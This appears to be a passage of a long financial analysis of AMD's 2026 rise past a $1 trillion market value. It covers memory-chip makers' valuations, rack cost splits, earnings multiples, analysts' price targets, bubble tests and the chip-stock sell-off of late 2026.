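AMD reached $1 trillion with almost the same quarterly revenue as Nvidia had forecast when it first reached that value. Micron got there with more than three times as much. Its investors were presumably allowing for another fall in memory prices, since the last one was recent. Reuters noted that demand for PCs and smartphones weakened after the pandemic and left memory makers with too many chips.

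Micron's share price shows how quickly opinions about the cycle can change. The company was worth about $108 billion in May 2025 and $1.01 trillion a year later, according to tbreak (2026). Its shares rose 19% on the day it passed $1 trillion, after the bank UBS raised its price target from $535 to $1,625. On June 25 a strong forecast took its value to $1.398 trillion, according to Cleveland Star's *Micron nears Tesla valuation as AI memory demand surges*. By July 27, 32 days later, it had fallen by about $404 billion to $994 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *美光科技总市值跌破1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese flash report. That loss was larger than AMD's value at the start of the year.

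Micron recovered by September and then fell below $1 trillion again. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Micron Is Down 30% From Its High* that the company's revenue had risen nearly 380% in a year and that analysts expected memory to become even scarcer through 2028. Investors were selling even though business was excellent, which makes sense only if they doubted it would last.

### Can long contracts prevent a memory bust?

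Micron has tried to make its sales more predictable. It had signed 16 long-term supply agreements by June, according to *Micron briefly surpassed Meta and Tesla in market value* (Popa, 2026). By October, customers had committed to more than 75% of its output for the following year.

Long-term agreements help memory makers if they oblige customers to keep buying at a reasonable price when supply improves. Some terms protect the buyer instead. TrendForce estimated that price ceilings in long-term agreements applied to nearly half of the memory that customers were buying. A ceiling limits what a memory maker earns during a shortage but doesn't stop prices from falling later. Protecting the supplier from that fall would require a minimum price or a large advance payment. Even then, a supplier may renegotiate with a struggling customer rather than lose its future orders.

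Prices were still rising late in 2026, though more slowly. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for DRAM as a whole, including HBM. It attributed the slowdown to the ceilings and to the limited ability of PC and smartphone makers to pay more. Suppliers were also adding capacity. SK hynix planned to sell ADRs in the US to help pay for a large HBM site in South Korea and a packaging plant in Indiana. These projects could ease the shortage, but they would also add to a glut if AI spending slowed before they opened.

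### How one rack's price reaches several chipmakers

A rough calculation for AMD's Helios shows how one purchase produces revenue for several companies. At $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, a rack with 72 GPUs costs between $1.8 million and $3.1 million. The example uses $2.4 million and assumes that AMD earns its company-wide gross margin of 55% and pays $15 a gigabyte for HBM. The $15 is an illustration, because AMD does not disclose its memory costs.

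| Recipient | Amount | Share of each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, as gross profit | $1.32 million | 55 cents |
| Makers of the 31 TB of HBM | $0.47 million | 19 cents |
| TSMC and all other suppliers | $0.61 million | 26 cents |

AMD also has to pay for research, sales staff and taxes out of its 55 cents. Its actual share is probably smaller, since Helios needs so much memory. Each extra dollar per gigabyte of HBM adds about $31,000 to the cost of a rack. If HBM cost $30 a gigabyte instead of $15, memory would take 39 cents of each dollar, and AMD would have to charge more or accept a lower margin. The memory shortage that made SK hynix and Micron trillion-dollar companies therefore raises AMD's costs.

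More of the seven companies can earn money from other parts of the rack. The CPUs need ordinary DRAM, and HPE's version of Helios has a switch designed with Broadcom. If a customer chose Nvidia's rack instead, the largest share of its spending would go to Nvidia rather than AMD, but TSMC and the memory makers would still be paid.

The companies' revenues also overlap. When AMD sells the rack in the example, it records $2.4 million in revenue, but the memory makers also record $470,000 for parts in it, and TSMC records its own portion. Adding up the chip companies' sales therefore overstates how much customers have spent.

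### Do seven valuations mean seven signs of demand?

The seven companies' revenue comes largely from the same buyers, so their success is weaker evidence that demand for AI is real than it would be if they had different customers. Meta and OpenAI, for example, are customers of both Nvidia and AMD. SamMobile (2026) lists Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the users of Samsung's memory.

If the seven companies' valuations rested on independent forecasts, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, all seven would be wrong together about once in 4,600 cases. If they all rested on one shared forecast, such as continued growth in hyperscalers' spending, all seven would be wrong together 30% of the time. The actual situation is between these extremes, but probably closer to the second for companies that sell mainly to AI data centers.

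The companies' market values provide some separate information because their businesses differ. TSMC makes chips for Apple, and memory makers supply phones and PCs. Broadcom's custom chips compete with AMD's GPUs, so its success partly reflects a belief that hyperscalers will buy fewer GPUs. Investors also distinguish between the companies from day to day. On September 21, for example, Broadcom had gained far less than AMD by mid-afternoon.

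Customer spending is the best evidence of demand for memory, since share prices reflect only what investors expect. Customers bought $192.6 billion of DRAM in one quarter and signed contracts for future years. But those purchases show only how much memory customers wanted in 2026, and fear of the shortage may have inflated them.

### Why AMD passed $1 trillion before Intel

Intel's shares rose faster than AMD's in 2026. By the afternoon of September 21, they were up 208% for the year, according to TechSpot, while AMD's were up about 187% at the close. But Intel was worth only $643.5 billion and would have needed to rise another 55% to reach $1 trillion.

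AMD reached $1 trillion and Intel did not mainly because AMD began the year worth far more. Assuming the number of shares changed little, these gains imply that Intel was worth about $209 billion at the start of 2026 and AMD about $349 billion. AMD had to grow to 2.9 times its starting value to reach $1 trillion, while Intel would have had to grow to 4.8 times.

AMD had a head start over Intel because investors expected it to grow more, even though Intel still had more revenue in September. AMD had been taking server customers from Intel for years, and KSL called it Nvidia's "closest rival" in GPUs. OpenAI's order in October 2025 had given AMD's GPU business a very large potential customer. Intel's recovery depended more on CPUs.

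Intel also owns factories, so its profits behave somewhat like a memory maker's. Its main production lines were full and CPU prices were rising, so each additional sale was probably very profitable. This may explain why its shares gained more than AMD's. But full factories limit growth, which was one of investors' worries when Intel's shares plunged in late October. AMD faced shortages too, but it could ask TSMC for more capacity without building a factory.

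## What must AMD earn to justify $1 trillion?

AMD has to earn about $25 billion a year to be worth $1 trillion at the price-to-earnings multiple investors were paying on September 21. It could come close in 2027 if its November sales forecast proves right. But a multiple that high makes sense only if profits keep growing fast, so most of AMD's value depends on the years after 2027. At Nvidia's lower multiple, AMD would need to earn about $61 billion a year, which is more than its likely gross profit in 2027.

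### What a multiple of 41 implies

On September 21, AMD's forward earnings multiple, its share price divided by expected earnings per share, was about 41. Nvidia's was 16.3, and AMD's ten-year average was 44, according to the Reuters story on KSL. Dividing AMD's share price by its multiple gives the earnings that analysts expected over the next 12 months:

$613.31 ÷ 41 ≈ $14.96 a share

On AMD's 1,659 million diluted shares, that is about $24.8 billion.

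At this price, AMD was expected to earn $2.44 for the year on every $100 of its shares. Ten-year US government bonds paid almost $5 a year on $100 with far less risk, so buying AMD made sense only if its profits would grow a great deal.

AMD was still far from earning $15 a share. It earned $1.66 a share on a non-GAAP basis in the second quarter, the latest it had reported by September. The table's past earnings come from Google Finance, and its 2026 forecast comes from Sharma.

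| Earnings measure | Earnings per share | Multiple at $613.31 |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP, four quarters to June 2026 | $3.90 | 157 |
| Non-GAAP, four quarters to June 2026 | $5.76 | 106 |
| Non-GAAP, second quarter of 2026 times four | $6.64 | 92 |
| Non-GAAP, analysts' August forecast for 2026 | $7.68 | 80 |
| Analysts' forecast for the next 12 months | $14.96 | 41 |

The multiple drops from 106 to 41 only because analysts expected AMD's earnings to rise to 2.6 times their recent level within a year. If AMD earns $10 a share instead of the expected $15, buyers on September 21 will have paid 61 times earnings.

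AMD's ten-year average price-to-earnings ratio of 44 is weak support for the price. AMD earned very little early in that period, which pushed the average up. It was also a much smaller company then, with more room to grow.

The shares look even more expensive on GAAP earnings. These were $1.38 a share in the second quarter, after deducting $503 million of share-based pay and $544 million of amortization, which spreads the cost of past acquisitions over many years (AMD, 2026). They also included a $483 million gain on investments. Without that gain, GAAP earnings would have been about $1.09 a share before any effect on taxes.

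Estimates of future profits can reasonably leave out amortization, since AMD paid for those acquisitions long ago. Share-based pay is a continuing cost, because without it AMD would have to pay employees more cash. Subtracting only share-based pay, after tax, lowers the second-quarter figure from $1.66 to about $1.40.

Published multiples can also use old earnings. Jadeja (2026), in *AMD's Data Center Sales Nearly Doubled and the Stock Is Jumping*, put AMD at 182 times past earnings in November. That matches the November 3 price of $483.90 divided by AMD's 2025 GAAP earnings of $2.65 a share. Earnings over the four quarters to September 2026 totaled $4.60 a share, which gives a multiple of 105.

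### AMD's 2027 outlook before and after the rally

AMD gave investors two outlooks for 2027, one before and one after the September rally. The table draws on Ehsan's *AMD Just Doubled Its Own Long-Term Growth Target for 2027* (2026) and the call transcript from Eastmoney.

| 2027 revenue | August 4 outlook | November 3 outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Server CPUs | up more than 70% | to double |
| Data Center segment | to more than double | over 80% of AMD's total |
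| Whole company | growth "substantially above" the old target of over 35% | up more than 80% |

The August outlook gave no figure for AMD's total revenue in 2027, but investors could estimate a minimum. Analysts expected revenue of $51.5 billion in 2026, including roughly $32 billion from data centers. Doubling the data center portion and keeping the rest unchanged gives about $84 billion for 2027. AMD's non-GAAP net profit was 24% of revenue in the second quarter. At that margin, it would earn about $20 billion in 2027, or $12 a share. Analysts who expected $15 a share were assuming faster growth than this minimum, or higher margins.

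The November outlook is easier to convert into dollar amounts. Ehsan estimated AMD's 2026 revenue at $52.2 billion by adding its revenue for the first nine months to the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast. Growth of 80% would raise that to $93.9 billion in 2027. In the third quarter, AMD's non-GAAP net profit was $3.47 billion on revenue of $13.38 billion (Blackwood, 2026), a margin of 26%. At the same margin, AMD would earn $24.4 billion in 2027, or about $14.70 a share.

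That is almost exactly what the September price required, but slightly later, because the September multiple covered the 12 months to September 2027 and this estimate covers the calendar year. The November outlook therefore supported the price at which AMD passed $1 trillion, but it didn't show that the shares had been cheap. It also surprised analysts less than the headline suggested, because they already expected growth of about 77%, according to MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026).

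AMD would earn more if its margin rose. Morgan Stanley expects 2027 revenue of $98.9 billion and earnings of $18.77 a share, according to 智通财经's *大摩上调AMD(AMD.US)目标价至550美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the bank's research. Those figures imply a profit of about $31 billion and a net margin of almost 32%. A margin that high is plausible because research and administrative costs usually grow more slowly than sales during a boom. But expensive memory is pushing AMD's gross margin down.

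### What AMD would need at Nvidia's multiple

If investors valued AMD's earnings as they valued Nvidia's, AMD would need a much larger profit:

$1,000 billion ÷ 16.3 ≈ $61 billion

AMD could not earn a net profit of about $61 billion on 2027 revenue of $94 billion. At a gross margin of 55%, it would have about $52 billion left after making its products, before paying for research, other staff and taxes. At a net margin of 26%, AMD would need revenue of about $236 billion, four and a half times its expected 2026 total.

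At Nvidia's multiple of 16.3, AMD's expected profit of $24.4 billion would make the company worth about $400 billion, or roughly $240 a share. More than half of AMD's value on September 21 therefore came from investors paying more for a dollar of its expected earnings than for a dollar of Nvidia's.

### Why the two multiples differ

When investors discount profits that grow at a steady rate forever, the multiple depends on only two numbers:

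multiple = 1 ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 4%, close to the economy's long-run growth in dollars, the multiple is 16.7. Nvidia's was 16.3, so investors were valuing it almost as if its profits would grow no faster than the economy after the next 12 months.

Investors may have expected less steady profits. If Nvidia's profits grew 25% a year for two more years, then fell by a third and grew 4% a year from there, the multiple at the same discount rate would be 16.2. A low multiple can therefore go with rapid growth if investors doubt that the profits will last. They have reason to doubt it, because Nvidia's large profits encourage customers to design their own chips and to support AMD as a second supplier.

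AMD's profits should also be easier to double because they are smaller. Nvidia's market value of $5.48 trillion and its multiple of 16.3 imply expected profits of about $336 billion, so it would have to earn another $336 billion a year to double them. AMD needs only another $25 billion, and it could get much of that by winning a small part of Nvidia's business.

AMD's server CPUs may also make part of its profit more durable. Morgan Stanley does not expect Intel to have a competitive product before the second half of 2028, 智通财经 reported.

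Risk should lower AMD's multiple. AMD's shares have tended to move almost two and a half times as much as the market, according to Google Finance, and its GPU sales depend on a few customers and a new product. Investors normally want a higher return for such risks, so expected growth has to explain the whole gap with Nvidia and also compensate for the added risk.

### A simple valuation of AMD

The example below adds up AMD's discounted future profits. It starts with 2027 revenue of $94 billion and a net margin of 26%. Profit then grows 33% a year until 2031 and 4% a year after that. The discount rate is 10%, and AMD has 1,632 million shares. These assumptions give a value of $991 billion, or 41 times the 2027 profit. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

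| Change | Value of AMD | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $991 billion | $607 |
| Growth of 25% a year to 2031 | $788 billion | $483 |
| Growth of 40% a year to 2031 | $1,201 billion | $736 |
| Net margin of 20% | $763 billion | $467 |
| Net margin of 32% | $1,220 billion | $748 |
| 1,952 million shares | $991 billion | $508 |
| Profit falls by a third in 2032, then grows 4% a year | $696 billion | $426 |
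| Discount rate of 12% | $723 billion | $443 |

Small changes in the assumptions change the value by hundreds of billions of dollars. About 83% of the $991 billion comes from profits after 2031, which nobody can forecast with much confidence. By then, AMD's annual profit would have reached $76 billion, more than three times the 2027 figure.

The higher share count includes both customer warrants in full. That row is somewhat too pessimistic, because it leaves out the profit from the GPUs that OpenAI and Meta would have to buy first.

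The example also favors AMD by treating all of its profit as cash that shareholders could receive. AMD's free cash flow in the third quarter was $554 million, about 16% of its non-GAAP profit, partly because it was building inventory for 2027. Broadcom's was $13.7 billion, according to Jadeja. If AMD has to keep putting most of its profit into inventory, buildings and customers' data centers, its shares are worth less than the table suggests.

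### AMD's long-term targets

In November 2025, AMD published targets of more than 35% annual revenue growth over three to five years and non-GAAP earnings of more than $20 a share within that time. Starting from 2025 revenue of $34.6 billion, 35% annual growth would bring revenue to $85 billion in 2028 and $155 billion in 2030.

AMD's outlook for 2027 is already above the 2028 figure. But in the valuation example, AMD needs revenue of about $221 billion in 2030, far more than the minimum implied by its long-term target. Ehsan pointed out that AMD has not replaced that target. Growth of only 18% a year would take AMD's revenue from $94 billion in 2027 to $155 billion in 2030. If its profit grew at that rate until 2031, AMD would be worth about $640 billion under the example's assumptions.

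The market may be large enough for AMD to do much better. AMD estimates that annual spending on computing chips of all kinds will approach $2 trillion by 2030, Sharma reported. Revenue of $221 billion would be about 11% of that. AMD has an interest in a high estimate, however.

The earnings target of $20 a share now looks easier to reach, since Morgan Stanley expects $27.59 in 2028. If AMD earned $20 a share, its September 21 closing price would still be 31 times earnings.

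### What analysts expected

Analysts disagreed widely about AMD even before the rally. Google Finance lists 24 price targets issued between August 4 and September 15, and half of them were below AMD's September 21 close of $615.52.

| Date in 2026 | Firm | Price target |
|---|---|---|
| August 4 | Baird | $1,250 |
| August 5 | UBS | $730 |
| August 5 | J.P. Morgan | $550 |
| August 5 | Morgan Stanley | $465 |
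| September 22 | Bernstein | $650 |
| September 25 | Bank of America | $720 |
| November 4 | Jefferies | $650 |
| By November 5 | Morgan Stanley | $550 |

On October 2, the average of 36 analyst price targets was $648, about 2% above the share price of $633.91. Without Baird's target, the average was about $631. Most analysts still recommended buying the shares, although as a group they expected almost no gain over the next year.

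Tristan Gerra of Baird made the most optimistic case. He raised his price target from $625 to $1,250 and forecast that AMD's revenue from AI GPU systems would reach $147 billion by 2030 (Sirois, 2026, *AMD's Massive Upside*). According to Sirois, investors' main doubt was how profitable those systems would be, because AMD had forecast a flat gross margin for the third quarter even though it was selling more of its expensive AI systems.

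Vivek Arya of Bank of America based his case on CPUs, expecting the server CPU market to grow from $61 billion in 2026 to $211 billion in 2030, according to The Bull's *AMD Shares Hit All-Time High As Price Target Raised* (2026). As evidence, he pointed to an $11.6 billion agreement under which Akamai will supply Anthropic with cloud computing that relies heavily on CPUs, though neither company has confirmed that AMD will provide the chips. Arya raised his price target by 16%, from $620 to $720, but raised his estimates for 2027 and 2028 by only 2% and 3%. Most of the increase in the target must therefore have come from a higher multiple or from counting profits further in the future.

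If AMD won 35% of the CPU market Arya forecasts and achieved Gerra's GPU forecast, the two businesses would bring in about $221 billion in revenue in 2030, the amount required in the valuation example. So unless AMD's margins rise, a value of $1 trillion depends on GPU revenue close to the forecast behind Wall Street's highest target.

Morgan Stanley was more skeptical, although it admired AMD's server business and preferred AMD to Intel. Its $550 target is about 20 times its forecast of AMD's 2028 earnings, while the leading GPU company trades at only about 10 times its 2028 earnings. The bank called AMD's premium too wide. It expects GPUs to bring in 46% of AMD's revenue in 2028. If they also produce 46% of its profit and should be valued at 10 times earnings, the rest of AMD has to be worth more than 28 times earnings to justify a multiple of 20 for the whole company.

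The bank also argued that the cost of the customer warrants should lower AMD's valuation, and that even doubling server revenue might not be enough to keep up with Arm-based competitors. Its scenarios ranged from $300 a share in the pessimistic case to $750 in the optimistic one. Jefferies kept its target at $650 after the same results, according to dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft AMD auf 'Buy'* (2026).

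AMD's shares have since fallen below even Morgan Stanley's target. They dropped as low as $370.40 in November, according to EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026), and traded at $448.31 on the morning of December 4, according to its *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). The December price is about 24 times Morgan Stanley's 2027 earnings forecast, down from 33 times at the September 21 close. The bank raised that forecast by a fifth in November, so the lower share price reflects a lower multiple, not lower expected earnings.

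## Was the rally a sign of excess?

By September 2026, chip shares had risen so far that a crash was slightly more likely than not, judging by earlier run-ups in US industries. By November 20, the PHLX chip index was 42.5% below its June peak. But the signs of excess come mostly from the first half of the year. The September rally took AMD only 5% above its June high, and shares were cheaper relative to expected profits than in March 2000. Ten weeks of prices are too few to show whether AMD was worth $1 trillion.

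### Who was buying?

If private investors had driven the rally with borrowed money, it would have been fragile, because lenders can force them to sell when prices fall. The Reuters story on KSL does not say who bought AMD on September 21. Analysts usually judge private investors' activity by four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Net purchases | Private investors' purchases minus their sales, which firms such as Vanda Research and JPMorgan estimate from trading records | Shares bought through funds, and trades wrongly attributed to private investors or to institutions |
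| Call options | Contracts that give the right to buy a share at a fixed price | The buyer's motive, since some buyers are limiting losses on other positions |
| Margin debt | Money that customers owe their brokers, which the US regulator FINRA publishes monthly | Which shares the customers bought, and borrowing outside brokerage accounts |
| Sentiment surveys | The share of investors who expect prices to rise | Whether people act on their answers |

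Purchases through funds matter for AMD. It was the largest holding of the iShares Semiconductor ETF, at 9.5%, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). Someone who put $1,000 into that fund bought about $95 of AMD without choosing that stock specifically.

Call options can push up a share's price even though each one has a seller as well as a buyer. A bank that sells a call on 100 AMD shares loses money if AMD rises, so it may buy 50 shares to protect itself. If the price goes up, the bank could lose more, so it buys more shares. It sells shares when the price falls, which makes the fall steeper.

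Borrowing also makes a fall steeper. US rules generally let investors borrow up to half the price of a share and require their own stake to stay above 25% of its value, though many brokers set stricter limits. An investor who bought AMD at $615.52 on September 21 with half the money borrowed would have owed $307.76 a share. The investor's stake would have fallen to 25% when the price reached $410.35. AMD closed at $404.40 on November 5, so this investor would have had to add money or sell.

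AMD's trading volume gives little evidence of a buying frenzy, which normally brings much heavier trading. On October 2 the shares reached $645.46, their highest price until then, but only 19.87 million were traded, slightly fewer than the average of 20.03 million listed by Google Finance. However, volume does not show who was trading, and one ordinary day does not rule out heavy speculation on others.

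Analysts were optimistic. Of the 36 who rated AMD at the start of October, 30 recommended buying and none recommended selling. They had also raised their price targets as the shares rose. Suji Desilva of Roth, for example, had a target of $500 in May and $650 in August.

### Funds that double the daily move

Some funds promise to return twice a share's daily gain or loss. To do this, a fund with $100 of investors' money takes a position worth $200, usually through contracts with banks, which buy the shares to protect themselves. The fund must then adjust the position every day. The example below assumes that AMD rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next.

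| | Start | After AMD rises 10% | After AMD falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's share price | $100 | $110 | $99 |
| Fund's position before adjusting | $200 | $220 | $216 |
| Investors' money in the fund | $100 | $120 | $96 |
| Position needed for the next day | $200 | $240 | $192 |
| Adjustment | none | buys $20 | sells $24 |

The fund buys after the rise and sells after the fall, so it adds to both moves. Its investors lose 4% over the two days, although AMD's price has fallen only 1%. The adjustment follows a simple formula, where L is the multiple the fund promises:

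amount to buy = L × (L − 1) × the share's daily return × the fund's assets

On September 21, when AMD rose 9.95%, funds that double its moves would have needed to make about $199 million of purchases for each $1 billion in assets. On a normal day, about 33.4 million AMD shares changed hands, worth about $20.5 billion. The funds would have needed about $10 billion in assets for their purchases to equal a tenth of normal trading.

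They could have had more influence late in the day, because they usually adjust their positions near the close. AMD rose from about $607 at 3 p.m. to $615.52, and their purchases may have contributed to that gain. Ordinary investors buying late would have had the same effect.

### Warnings and replies

Official warnings about AI shares began well before AMD reached $1 trillion. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, especially those of technology companies focused on AI. It noted that US valuations were close to those of the dot-com boom and that the five biggest companies in the S&P 500 made up a large share of the index. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, made a similar comparison with the internet boom that month. Both were discussing the market as a whole rather than AMD.

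Those warnings were of little use for deciding when to sell. The chip index ended 2025 at 7,083.13 and was still 32% higher on December 4, 2026, after the autumn's heavy losses. An investor who heeded the warnings and sold at the end of 2025 missed that gain.

Morgan Stanley doubted that AMD's profits were worth such a high multiple, even if demand for AI did not collapse.

Those who defended the price pointed out that chipmakers were already earning large profits, unlike many internet companies in 2000, and that AMD had more orders than it could fill.

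Profits and shortages don't rule out an excessive share price. Cisco, which sold networking equipment, was also profitable in 2000 and struggled to meet its orders. When demand fell the following year, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Shortages encourage customers to order more than they need, and some of AMD's customers still have to raise the money to pay for their orders.

The fall in chip stocks in the summer of 2026 is better evidence against a frenzy in September. The chip index reached its record close of 14,634.72 on June 22 and then fell 20.6% in July, according to Ehsan's (2026) *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. At the end of September it was almost 14% below that record. Investors had already become more cautious about most chipmakers when AMD passed $1 trillion.

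AMD had made most of its gains by the end of June. Its market value first passed $900 billion on June 15, when the shares traded near $558 (Moadel, 2026, *AMD Jumps 8% to a Record High, NVIDIA Climbs 4%*). The shares rose 173% from the end of 2025 to their June 30 high, then another 5% by the September 21 close. AMD raised its outlook for 2027 between those two dates, so if the price was excessive in September, it had been nearly as excessive in June.

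### A test for a bubble

The economist Eugene Fama defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall. Testing for one requires a rule that uses only information available before the fall. The looser definition people often use, any large rise followed by a large fall, can't be applied until prices have fallen, and it includes falls caused by bad news no one could have expected.

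Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for such a rule in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They searched US data since the 1920s for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They used five-year returns to exclude industries that were only recovering from an earlier collapse. They found 40 cases. They counted a case as a crash if prices fell at least 40% within the next two years.

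Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash. The risk grew with the size of the rise.

| Two-year gain above the market's | Share of run-ups that crashed |
|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

Fama was partly right. On average, industries did no worse than the market after a run-up, because large gains in some made up for crashes in others. Selling after every run-up would have spared investors many crashes but would not have reliably made them richer.

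Chip shares almost certainly met the study's threshold in September 2026. The chip index closed the month at 12,628.62, up about 143% from about 5,200 two years earlier. Chip shares would have missed the threshold only if the S&P 500 had gained more than 43% over the same period, to above 8,200. The S&P 500 was at about 7,690 on November 4, just before the worst of the sell-off. On this evidence, the chance of a crash was a little over one half.

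That estimate is imprecise. Even if the 40 cases were independent, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 37% to 68%. Several run-ups happened during the same booms, so the study provides less evidence than 40 independent cases would. The chip index also weights companies differently from the study's industry portfolios.

Greenwood and colleagues found that other features of a run-up, including its speed, share price volatility, trading volume and new share sales, help predict a crash. The chip index more than doubled between the end of 2025 and June 22, and both the speed of that rise and the index's volatility are warning signs. SK hynix's plan to sell new shares in the US is another, but AMD's trading volume was ordinary.

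By the study's definition, the crash probably did happen. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index rose 1,179.46 points on Monday, November 23, and fell 755.55 points the next day to 8,832.50. These figures put its close on Friday, November 20, at 8,408.59, which is 42.5% below the June record. A fall of that size counts as a crash if chip shares had met the study's run-up threshold by June. They probably had, since in June the index was more than two and a half times its level two years earlier.

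Whether the fall counts as a 40% crash depends on which reasonable choice of data is used. Month-end closes, which are common in studies of long periods, give a fall of at most 35.5% to November 30. From the end of September to November 20, the fall was 33.4%. An investor who bought chip shares during the September rally had suffered a severe loss, but not yet a 40% crash.

### Valuations in March 2000 and September 2026

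A fair comparison with the dot-com boom has to use the same measure for both dates. The table uses the forward earnings multiple.

| | March 2000 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | about 25 | just under 19 |
| A leading supplier of the boom's equipment | Cisco: more than 100 | Nvidia: 16.3 |
| AMD | not given | 41 |

On this measure, the whole market was about a quarter cheaper in September 2026 than in March 2000. AMD was expensive compared with Nvidia but far cheaper than Cisco had been.

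Government bonds were also less attractive relative to shares in 2026 than in 2000. In March 2000, a multiple of 25 meant expected earnings of $4 for every $100 of shares, while ten-year US government bonds yielded a little over 6%. In September 2026, a multiple of 19 meant expected earnings of about $5.30, while the bonds yielded just under 5%. Investors in 2000 therefore needed much faster growth to justify choosing shares over bonds.

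The forward multiple has a serious weakness, because a boom can inflate analysts' profit forecasts and make overpriced shares look cheap. A multiple of 19 would become 25 if earnings came in 24% below forecast. This is a particular problem for chipmakers, whose profits depend on how long data center spending lasts.

Some analysts avoid forecasts by dividing prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. By this measure, among others, the market already looked close to dot-com levels in 2025. But the ten-year average makes companies whose profits have permanently grown look overpriced. AMD's multiple would be enormous and almost useless for judging the company's future.

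The comparison makes a repeat of 2000 look less likely but doesn't rule one out. The chip index fell more than 80% from its March 2000 peak to its 2002 low, and took about 18 years to recover. Lower multiples limit the damage if investors' mood changes, but they offer much less protection if profits collapse.

### AMD's shares after September 21

AMD stayed near or above $1 trillion for only a few weeks. The stock closed at $633.91 on October 2, with a market value of $1.03 trillion. On October 6 it reached an all-time high of about $658.52, according to EconoTimes. By October 30 it was more than 20% below that high.

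| Date | AMD's share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 21 | $615.52 | First close above $1 trillion |
| October 6 | about $658.52 (day's high) | All-time high |
| October 30 | $504.80 | Intel's shares plunge after a weak forecast |
| November 4 | $488.78 | First trading day after AMD's results |
| November 5 | $404.40 | Investors fear limits on data centers |
| November 12 | about $585 | End of a five-day rebound |
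| November 13 | about $535 | AI hardware shares fall |
| November 27 | $418.68 | Partial recovery from the November low of $370.40 |
| December 3 | $490.43 | Chip index closes above 10,000 |
| December 4 | about $451 | Report that OpenAI is behind its revenue target |

The largest one-day fall came on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. AMD lost 17.3% as 69.8 million shares traded, more than twice the average, according to Lincoln's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%* (2026). The chip index fell 12.25%. Investors feared that Democrats would use their victories to restrict data center construction. Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors called the selloff "a true panic", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026).

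Few investors seem to have prepared for this. The VIX, which measures the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, rose almost 70% that day to 28.18. It must have been about 16.6 the day before, below its long-run average of almost 20. Investors had known the election date for years, and local opposition to data centers was already growing, so only the result and its possible consequences were new.

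AMD then gained about 45% in five trading days, reaching about $585 on November 12. It fell more than 8% on Friday, November 13, along with makers of servers and networking parts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) attributed the drop to a change of mood about AI spending, not to news about the companies. AMD's sales prospects can hardly have improved by nearly half within a week, so the rebound suggests that the November 5 price was too low, the November 12 price was too high, or investors had very little idea what the shares were worth.

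On November 19 AMD fell almost 8% again, losing roughly $67 billion in market value. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, gave three possible causes: a short seller's report about sales to China, investors selling AMD to buy shares in Anthropic, and a reversal in the wider market. Short sellers profit when a share falls, so they have an interest in publishing bad news. If investors sold AMD to buy Anthropic, they had not lost faith in AI.

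The next day the chip index fell 10.73%. It rose 14.03% on November 23, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and then fell 7.88% on November 24. Ehsan found only two other cases since 1994 in which a gain of at least 10% came immediately before a fall of at least 7%: in March 2020, during the pandemic crash, and in April 2025, after a pause in US tariffs.

In early December, AMD's stock recovered part of its losses. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Jumps Against the Tide as Nvidia Sinks During Huang Hearing* (2026) linked the stock's rise on December 3 to a partnership with Waymo, the robotaxi company. The recovery ended the next day, when the stock fell 8%.

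That fall is the most relevant to AMD's valuation because it concerned a customer's revenue. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Ehsan. International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits* (2026) linked the fall to concern about future spending on computing power. OpenAI has agreed to buy only 1 of the 6 gigawatts it plans to get from AMD, so slower growth makes the other 5 less certain.

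At about $451 a share, AMD was worth about $740 billion and was 27% below its September 21 close. It had not returned to $1 trillion since October, and its November high of $594 was below the roughly $610 it needed. Most of the loss was common to the industry. From October 30 to December 4, AMD fell about 11% and the chip index fell 12%. AMD was still worth more than twice what it was at the end of 2025.

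### Why ten weeks can't settle the question

AMD's shares move so much that a fall of 27% in ten weeks is not unusual. Suppose their normal volatility is 60% a year, a plausible figure for a company like AMD. Over the 74 days from September 21 to December 4, a typical move in either direction would be:

60% × √(74 ÷ 365) ≈ 27%

AMD's shares could have fallen this far even if the September price was a sensible estimate of its future profits, and they could have risen as much even if that price was far too high. Much of the news that moved the shares, such as the election result and OpenAI's slower growth in the autumn, came after September 21. A fall caused by such news shows that buying AMD was risky, but not that buyers ignored the facts they had.

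AMD's history shows that a fall in its share price can be a misleading sign that the earlier price was too high. The shares dropped 67% from their 2021 high of $164.46 to their 2022 low of $54.57, according to StatMuse, and many people could reasonably have called the 2021 price a bubble. But an investor who bought at that high and held on had 2.7 times their original investment on December 4, 2026, even after the autumn's losses.

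Earlier falls in the chip index were also followed by very different outcomes. In October and November 2026, the index fell more than 10% in consecutive months for the first time since 2008. The 2008 losses came near the bottom of the market, and a long recovery followed. Two similar monthly losses in 2000 came early in a decline that lasted two more years.

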